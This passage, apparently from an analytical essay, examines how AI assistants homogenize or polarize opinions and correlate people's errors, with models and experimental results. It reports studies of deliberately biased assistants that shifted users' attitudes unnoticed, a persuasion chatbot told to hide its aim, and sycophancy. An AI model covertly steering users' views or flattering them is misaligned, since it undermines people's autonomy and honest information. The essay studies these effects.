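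Sourati and colleagues published their work as an opinion paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in March 2026, according to Julia Grimmett of the University of Southern California. It argues for a position and does not systematically review all the available studies. Most of its evidence on users comes from text they produced with an assistant's help. Sourati and colleagues also note the lack of long-term studies of how reliance on AI affects reasoning.

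*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that gives an idea of the size of the effect. Participants spent about five minutes on each of two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. They worked alone, with one assistant (Claude or ChatGPT), or with both assistants in different roles. A language model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers calculated the average similarity between key points within each group.

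| Help with writing | Average similarity of key points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants in different roles | 0.737 |

Both kinds of help improved the essays, but using one assistant made people's ideas significantly more alike (p = 0.033). The difference in similarity score was only 0.013, and the score alone doesn't show how many distinct arguments the group lost. The one-assistant group included both Claude and ChatGPT users, so the effect might be larger in a town where everyone used the same assistant.

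The group with two assistants looks almost as diverse as the group with none, but it did not differ significantly from the one-assistant group (p = 0.065). Any difference could also come from the roles given to the two assistants rather than from adding a second model. For argumentative essays, for example, one of them had instructions to raise counterarguments. Random assignment also makes the results less reliable here than it usually would, because only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays.

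In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. The participants' writing and later survey answers shifted towards that side. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. When an assistant suggested biased completions as participants typed, their attitudes moved towards the position the completions favoured. The same suggestions had less effect when shown as static text, and warnings about the bias did not help. Scientific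 American reported that attitudes shifted even among people who did not use the suggestions.

These assistants were deliberately biased, so the results show what such tools can do, not what ordinary ones do. Kumar and colleagues measured ideas but not attitudes, while the autocomplete experiments focused on attitudes, so it remains unclear whether people who borrow an assistant's arguments also adopt its position.

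Texts can become more alike even as the opinions in them seem more extreme. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers appear more extreme, but readers' impressions of the writers also varied less on 22 of 29 attributes. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points because AI assistance made hesitant writers sound much more confident and hardly changed how the others sounded. Readers would therefore have more trouble telling which writers were sure of their opinions.

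### When a thousand people share an error

On questions with a right answer, the cost of relying on one source depends on how strongly people's errors correlate. Suppose n people each make an estimate with a typical error of σ (the standard deviation), and the errors of any two people correlate at r. The typical error of the group's average is then

σ √{[1 + (n − 1)r] / n}

This is a special case of the formula Razaq and Altafini use for the variance of a group's average. Their formula adds all the variances and covariances and divides the sum by n². The next table shows the result for σ = 20.

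| Number of people | Independent errors | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.32 | 6.60 | 8.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 6.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 6.32 |

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand people are about as informative as ten independent ones. A million are hardly better, because a larger sample averages out individual errors but not the shared one.

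People's errors can correlate at 0.1 even if they follow an assistant only loosely. Suppose residents' own errors are independent, the assistant is no more accurate than a typical resident, and everyone moves a quarter of the way towards its estimate. Their errors then correlate at 0.1. Each resident's typical error falls from 20 to 15.8, because combining two estimates cancels some of the error in each. But the typical error of the town's average rises from 0.6 to 5.0, so a council that relies on that average is worse off.

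Experiments confirm that people adopt an AI system's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images made of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI system recommended the wrong answer, participants who received its recommendations were wrong 32% to 35% of the time, while those without it were wrong 4% of the time on the same images. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of trials when the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed.

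If a third of people adopt a wrong answer, a majority vote will usually still be right, but an average of numerical estimates shifts with every person who moves towards the wrong number.

To measure r, researchers need to ask many factual questions and record whether each person's answer was too high or too low. They can then correlate the errors of pairs of people across the questions. They also need a group that answers without help, because people share misconceptions that have nothing to do with AI. For example, most of the Zurich students underestimated the length of a border. The assistant's effect is how much higher r is among people who use it than in the group without help.

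### Several assistants that err alike

Having several assistants to choose from spreads the risk only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the thousand residents split equally among several assistants, each as accurate as the one above, and again move a quarter of the way towards the answer they get. The table shows the typical error of the town's average.

| Correlation between the assistants' errors | One assistant | Five assistants | 100 assistants |
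|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

When the correlation between assistants' errors is 0.8, using five assistants removes less than a tenth of the error, and adding another 95 makes almost no difference. To estimate this correlation, an auditor would have to ask the models factual questions and compare their errors. The similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 that Jiang and colleagues found between models can't be used instead, because two models may describe a street in nearly the same words and give different traffic counts, or use different words and repeat the same wrong figure.

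The same problem affects interfaces that show a user several AI characters with different perspectives. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes such interfaces as an alternative to the single chatbot. The characters may well give users a wider range of arguments, but they typically run on the same underlying model, so they are all likely to share its factual errors.

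Using several models together can help more with finding arguments than with correcting errors. When Kim and colleagues asked five models for diverse essays, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments made by human writers, and the five together produced 74%. Together, they found almost every argument that several people had made, but only 68% of those that a single person had made.

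### When a shared source is better than many separate judgements

A shared source can be accurate enough to justify the loss of diversity. Suppose everyone simply adopts the answer of an assistant with a typical error of τ. Each person becomes more accurate if τ is below σ. The average of the whole group improves only if

τ² < σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

where r is the correlation between people's errors before they use the assistant. For a large group whose errors are correlated, this means roughly that τ must be below σ√r.

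If an assistant has a typical error of 5 and a thousand residents each have a typical error of 20, each resident benefits greatly from copying the assistant. But if the residents' own errors were independent, copying raises the typical error of the town's average from 0.6 to 5. If their errors were already correlated at 0.1, copying lowers it from 6.35 to 5. Copying also improves the average if all residents have the same constant bias, such as guessing 10 too low, because averaging does not remove it. In the formula, the square of such a bias is added to the right-hand side.

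Diverse judgement is therefore better when people make different mistakes and someone combines their answers. A good shared source is better when people tend to be wrong in the same direction, or when each person acts on their own answer and nobody pools them. Even then, relying on a shared source may do harm if everyone's decisions affect everyone else. Sourati and colleagues cite work showing that decisions in a complex system can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even the best one available.

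The best weight to give an assistant can be very different for an individual and for a group. If residents' own errors are independent and they all use the same assistant, a resident who wants the most accurate personal estimate should give the assistant 94% of the weight, but the town's average is most accurate when everyone gives the assistant less than 2%. A council can avoid this conflict by asking residents for their own estimates before they consult anything.

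### How errors spread in discussion

Discussion also correlates people's errors. In Zurich, just seeing the other students' estimates or their average made the answers less diverse. But members of a discussion group share their errors mainly with one another. Suppose the thousand residents talk in 250 separate groups of four, and each group settles on the average of its members' independent estimates. Everyone in a group then has the same error, typically 10. But some groups are too high and others too low, so the typical error of the town's average is still 0.6, the same as if nobody had talked.

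When all the residents consult one assistant, no group has a different error to offset the one they share. Discussion can have the same effect if every group hears the same rumour or defers to the same local expert, so the effect depends on how many people a source reaches, not on whether it is a machine.

Researchers comparing people's reasons should compare people from different discussion groups as well as people from the same one. Two people from the same group will probably give similar reasons because they heard each other, so a study that compares only such pairs may make discussion seem to homogenize reasons more than an assistant does. If reasons are similar within groups but differ between them, the town still has many arguments, whereas an assistant may give the same few to people who have never met. Kumar and colleagues had no group in which people discussed the essay questions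 with one another, so their experiment can't show which arrangement preserves more ideas.

A common source is also harder to notice when the dialogues are private. Two neighbours who find they have the same figure for traffic on their street may take the match as confirmation, even though both got the figure from the same assistant. This kind of double counting was common in the Indian village experiments. Researchers can test for it by asking people how sure they are before and after they learn that someone else agrees with them, and again after they learn where that person got the answer.

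## Assistant behaviours that would change the aggregate result

The test case is again the five residents who rate the street closure 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. With anchoring (λ) of 0.5, an assistant with a slope (m) of 0.5 and a neutral point (ν) of 60 raises their average from 50 to 53.3 and lowers their standard deviation from 28.3 to 18.9. The calculations below change one feature of this setup at a time.

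### Agreeing less, and disagreeing politely

If the assistant stopped adjusting its stance to each user (m = 0), the standard deviation would fall to 14.1 and the average would rise to 55. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* supports the predicted fall in standard deviation, since an ordinary assistant made people converge and added sycophancy cancelled that effect. The experiment didn't include an assistant less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it can't show how much further people would converge. Lowering m is risky for a developer, because users may ignore a stance too far from their own or switch to a more agreeable product.

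An assistant that argues against each user's view (m = −0.5) would leave the residents' opinions with a standard deviation of 11.3 and an average of 56. Hruschka and Appel tested chatbots of this kind in two experiments with 1,035 Americans, reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated four issues, including gun regulation and the war in Ukraine, and then discussed the one on which their view was most extreme, knowing that they were talking to an AI.

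One chatbot argued bluntly against participants' views. A second hedged its counterarguments and acknowledged the participant's points, and a third did the same but also asked questions, to imitate active listening. A control group chatted about firefighters. The second experiment left out the chatbot that was polite but asked no questions.

Compared with a control group that chatted about firefighters, the blunt chatbot and the one that asked questions moved opinions towards the middle of the scale by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations respectively. That is roughly 0.3 points on a scale whose extremes are 5 points from the middle. Politeness made no detectable difference to this shift, but it strongly affected how people felt about their opponents. On a feeling thermometer, people who had talked to the questioning chatbot rated opponents 0.23 standard deviations warmer than the control group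 did, and 0.55 warmer than people who had talked to the blunt chatbot did. The blunt chatbot therefore left people colder towards opponents than the control conversation did.

Hruschka and Appel measured all this straight after the conversation, and in the first experiment alone the groups' opinions did not differ significantly. Their measure of extremity also doesn't register whether people change sides, since someone who goes from 9 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 counts as one point more moderate. When participants later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, those who had used the polite chatbot were no more receptive than the rest.

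An assistant's effect on opinion depends on whether the assistant or the user argues the opposing side. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay. Those who defended their own view against a chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. When people argued the opposing case themselves, the chatbot moved their opinions no further than an essay did. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are imprecise.

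An assistant may not need to give counterarguments to soften extreme positions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in all. In one, a chatbot prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position, and extreme positions on a gun regulation softened more than they did after reflective writing.

### Several positions and several voices

An assistant could also set out several defensible positions. Suppose it makes one case for a rating of 30 (keep the cars but widen the pavements) and another for 80 (close the street except for early deliveries). If users weigh the two equally, the effect is the same as a single stance at 55. If each user is influenced only by the nearer position, the residents end up at 20, 30, 40, 75 and 85. Their average stays at 50 and their standard deviation falls only to 25.5, so most of the disagreement remains. But the gap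 between the residents who began at 50 and 70 grows from 20 points to 35, and the town begins to look like two camps. Offering more positions would reduce this problem, but if they included every resident's own view, nobody would move, just as with full mirroring.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh and colleagues propose interfaces with several AI characters. They note that researchers mostly evaluate such ideas with automated metrics or expert ratings, and they call for studies with real users. They also cite evidence that a model can drift noticeably from an assigned character within about eight turns, so the characters may not stay distinct for long.

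An assistant can also be more influential when it speaks as several agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people into group chats with three agents, all based on GPT-4o. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them, and their confidence also rose quickly. Change was slowest when one agent disagreed and two agreed, and some participants dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men". On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

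Someone who consults three assistants and gets the same answer may become much surer of it, even if all three make the same mistake. Lee and Lee suggest labels that show whether agents draw on the same sources. Models that really differ would preserve a little more disagreement. If each resident picked at random between an assistant with a neutral point of 40 and one with 80, the standard deviation would be about 20.0 instead of 18.9, and the average would stay at about 53.3.

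### What the assistant remembers and passes on

To stop memory from raising the slope, an assistant answering a contested question could leave out the person's remembered opinions but still use what it knows about their circumstances. If this lowered the slope from 0.5 to 0.3, the standard deviation would be 16.6 and the average 54.1. A baker would still get an answer about flour deliveries. Her trade hints at her opinion, but *Framing the Narrative* found that such hints change answers far less than a stated ideology does. However, some users want an assistant to remember what they think, and they would have to repeat it.

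An assistant could also report that the town's average in a survey is 50, and pass on the shopkeeper's point that her deliveries arrive before seven. If the survey figure made up half of the assistant's neutral point, ν, then ν would drop from 60 to 55 and the residents' average would settle at 51.7. The spread would not change, but more people would hear more of the local reasons.

Information about what other people think can correct false impressions of them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American partisans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with them. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them but claimed to be from the other party reduced the gap participants perceived between the parties' positions by about a fifth, and affective polarization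 by about a tenth, compared with talking to one that agreed and claimed to be from their own party. Participants' own positions didn't change, and almost all the effects had vanished a month later. An assistant would need real survey data to correct such impressions, because a chatbot posing as a Republican doesn't provide evidence of what Republicans think.

Showing people numbers about others can also pressure them to conform, as it did in Zurich. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI summary in simulated discussion threads with 144 people. It found that percentages of agreement amplified social effects. Reporting reasons without a headcount may be safer, though it leaves people unsure how common each view is.

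Retraining an assistant on local opinion would move its neutral point to the town's average of 50. Each town would then keep its own average, so towns that disagree would stay as far apart as before, but people within each town would become more alike. Slower retraining leaves the assistant out of date, and its effect on opinion is less predictable and depends on whether the older data were more representative than the new.

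### Disclosing intent and warning users

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this rule a week before it took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy, and varied only the notice on the screen.

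| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the aim halved the shift, but it also made people rate the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The notice revealed the aim, the method and an instruction to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

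An ordinary assistant has no aim to persuade that it could disclose, but a general warning may work as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

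In both experiments the chatbot was trying to persuade, so a warning may do less against an ordinary assistant. Warnings about biased autocomplete suggestions did not work. If a warning halved the effect of the assistant, the residents' standard deviation would be 23.6 and their average 51.7. The town would keep more of its disagreement because the warning would weaken the assistant's influence on everyone, including any influence towards the truth. Orchinik and Rand call for research on warnings that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

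The effect may also be smaller on a population than on an individual. When residents also talk to one another, and both λ and reliance (β) are 0.1, halving reliance only reduces the final weight of a fixed ν from 47% to 31%.

### The Habermas Machine

An assistant can also help people influence one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It collects each side's views separately, as a human mediator might, and then proposes a text that all of them might accept.

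Each group usually has five members, who never talk to one another directly. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.
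3. The members rank the leading statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The system used Chinchilla, an old and fairly small language model, so a current system might do better.

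Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority, measured as a percentage of the group's members, grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority raises the lead by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Because the measure is based only on which side people take, and not on how far apart their views are, it can't show how much the spread of opinion narrowed.

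In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. This suggests that mediation did more than expose people to other views. But those people didn't discuss anything, so the experiment does not show that the system works better than a conversation. The AI may not be essential, because opinions converged by a similar amount on the questions where a human mediator's statement won.

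The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of the groups on average. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so a minority can evidently have a strong influence on a group's statement and still lose members.

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. If the groups had only been converging on their own averages, the shifts should mostly have cancelled out across groups. The researchers found no significant relationship between the shifts and the AI's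 own lean (p = 0.15), but a test this small could have missed a modest one.

In the model, this mediator is an assistant whose neutral point comes from the group. If its statement equalled the five residents' average, their opinions would end up where they do after a fully mixed discussion, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1.

### Criticism of the machine and later systems

Critics accept most of these results but object to the goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system confines people to a private space and leaves them only to supply and rate opinions. An AI model also drafted the questions and the designers vetted them, so participants did not set their own agenda. *Accountable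 Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the philosopher Volpe as saying that Habermas himself never held that deliberation should aim at consensus.

Tessler and colleagues had already noted that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. Their follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, concedes that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and that a policy agreed without trust may be hard to carry out. It also warns that statements for very large groups could become bland. To address this, it proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, with residents able to check each stage.

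Another problem is that AI mediation could discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI mediator could then produce agreement among participants while sceptics stayed away.

Later systems differ in how much of the discussion they leave to people. In *Beyond Moderation*, an AI drafts consensus statements during an online discussion, and people vote on them. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants have limited time to read and write. This saves effort, but people who delegate a discussion miss the chance to change their minds during it.

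A more modest approach is for the assistant to prepare people for a conversation without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three. Some had first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. An AI judge rated their discussions 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of people who had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had answered similar questions in writing. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. People who used the chatbot shifted their opinions during the reflection, while those in the other groups shifted theirs during the discussion.

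### Bots and summaries in a group discussion

An AI can join a discussion just to raise arguments that the participants have missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five chatted for ten minutes about whether healthcare should use AI. At three points, a bot compared the chat with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts and raised one that was missing.

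In the first experiment, groups with the bot voiced 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages ranged from 16.2 to 17.4 with the bot, compared with 15.4 without it. The gain was largest when the bot had the title of moderator, and labelling it as an AI made no significant difference. However, the bot did not make participation more equal, and in most versions of the second experiment people felt the discussion represented different views less well.

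Three prompts therefore added between one and two arguments to each discussion. In a group like Ana's, where everyone leans the same way, most of the missing arguments would be for the other side, so adding them should reduce group polarization. The gain may be smaller across a whole town, because every group's bot draws on the same list.

The result also depends on whether the AI makes its own arguments or relays a person's. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this in 24 Korean groups, each with one junior member and three seniors. When an AI raised its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less isolated. When it relayed the juniors' messages, the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted the messages as machine-made.

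AI summaries reach people who never read the whole discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated platforms. Users who saw an AI summary wrote better comments but engaged less with the thread, and their comments resembled the summary more closely. A summary can therefore make a debate more thoughtful while making the reasons people give more alike.

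### The behaviours compared

The table starts from the same assistant as before, which leaves the five residents with an average of 53.3 and a standard deviation of 18.9. The averages and standard deviations come from the model, and the entries on reasons are predictions, except in the last two rows.

| Behaviour | Quantity changed | Average | Standard deviation | Variety of reasons | Evidence from people | Main cost |
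|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree less | m = 0 | 55 | 14.1 | More opposing arguments for each user | Indirect | Some users stop listening |
| Argue politely against each user | m = −0.5 | 56 | 11.3 | As above | Hruschka and Appel | Softens justified views too |
| Offer two positions | ν = 30 or 80, whichever is nearer | 50 | 25.5 | Wider than with one position | None on spread | Two camps may form |
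| Leave out remembered opinions | m = 0.3 | 54.1 | 16.6 | Little change | Only on the answers given | Users must repeat themselves |
| Report local views | ν = 55 | 51.7 | 18.9 | Wider if it includes reasons | Indirect | Pressure to conform |
| Warn users | Reliance, with half the effect | 51.7 | 23.6 | Fewer borrowed reasons | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr; Orchinik and Rand | Weakens good information too |
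| Use differing models | ν = 40 or 80, at random | 53.3 | 20.0 | Wider if the models really differ | Lee and Lee, on agreement between agents | False confidence when models agree |
| Retrain on local opinion | ν = 50 | 50 | 18.9 | More local | None | Towns stay apart |
| Mediate a group | ν = the group's average, m = 0 | 50 | 14.1 | Depends on the statement | Tessler and colleagues | People never meet |
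| Add missing arguments | Pool of arguments | Depends on the arguments | Depends on the arguments | 5–13% more per group | Vuk and colleagues | Discussion feels less representative |
| Summarise a discussion | Shared starting point | Not modelled | Not modelled | Comments closer to the summary | Heseltine and colleagues | Less engagement |

### The price of a lower slope

Lowering the slope reduces polarization but also gives the neutral point more influence over everyone. In the linear model the two effects are equal, so an assistant that removes a third of the spread also moves the average a third of the way to ν.

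Suppose opinions in a larger town follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, and anyone above 50 would vote for the closure. The assistant's neutral point is 60 and λ is 0.5.

| Slope (m) | Standard deviation | Average | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 18.2 | 46.4 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 50 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 52.5 | 60% |

The assistant that reduces disagreement most also reverses the result of the vote. It can do this without strongly favouring the closure or treating anyone differently.

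A developer who wants less disagreement has to accept a change in the average, the vote or both, wherever the neutral point ν is set. If ν were 45, the town's average, an assistant with a slope of 0 would leave the average unchanged, but support would fall from 40% to 31% because moderate supporters would drop below 50. If ν were 50, support would stay at 40%, but the average would rise to 47.5.

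### Who should choose the neutral point

Some people would want assistants to draw everyone towards expert opinion. This is easiest to defend on factual questions, such as whether the climate is warming, because a user who moves towards the consensus also becomes more accurate. On the street closure, experts can estimate the effect on trade and air quality, but they have no special authority on how much each should matter. In practice the developer would choose ν by deciding which experts to trust. A user who spots a mistake can correct it in their own conversation, but the assistant will still repeat it to everyone else. Users would need to see the sources behind ν and have a way to get the developer to change it if they wanted to contest ν itself.

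Others want to preserve a range of views. One reason, given by Hruschka and Appel, is that conflict sometimes comes from a marginalized group's demand for equal rights, and a chatbot that softened the demand would help those who deny the group these rights. They also say that views such as racism and sexism fall outside the range in which depolarization is a reasonable goal. Somebody therefore has to decide which positions an assistant presents as defensible, instead of choosing a single ν. Vuk and colleagues used their expert survey to draw up the list of positions for their bot. A town could instead include any position that a minimum share of residents hold, and let people petition to add others. People could then challenge the choice, although a popular falsehood could also qualify.

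A third view is that an assistant should leave opinions where they are. In the linear model, full mirroring does so on average, but Batista and Griffiths showed that it can make individuals surer of what they already think. An assistant that refuses to take a side avoids stating a ν, but its selection of facts can still favour one. A balanced summary also has a neutral point, because its writer decides what counts as the middle. To establish this kind of neutrality, a developer has to measure users' opinions against a control group, since inspecting the answers alone isn't enough.

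For questions of value, the strongest case is for a neutral point that comes from the people affected. The Habermas Machine derives one from the members of a group, who can criticise its statement before they accept it. Users of a private assistant cannot do this. Publishing the assistant's estimated slope and neutral point for each contested issue, along with the test conversations behind them, would at least let users challenge those estimates.
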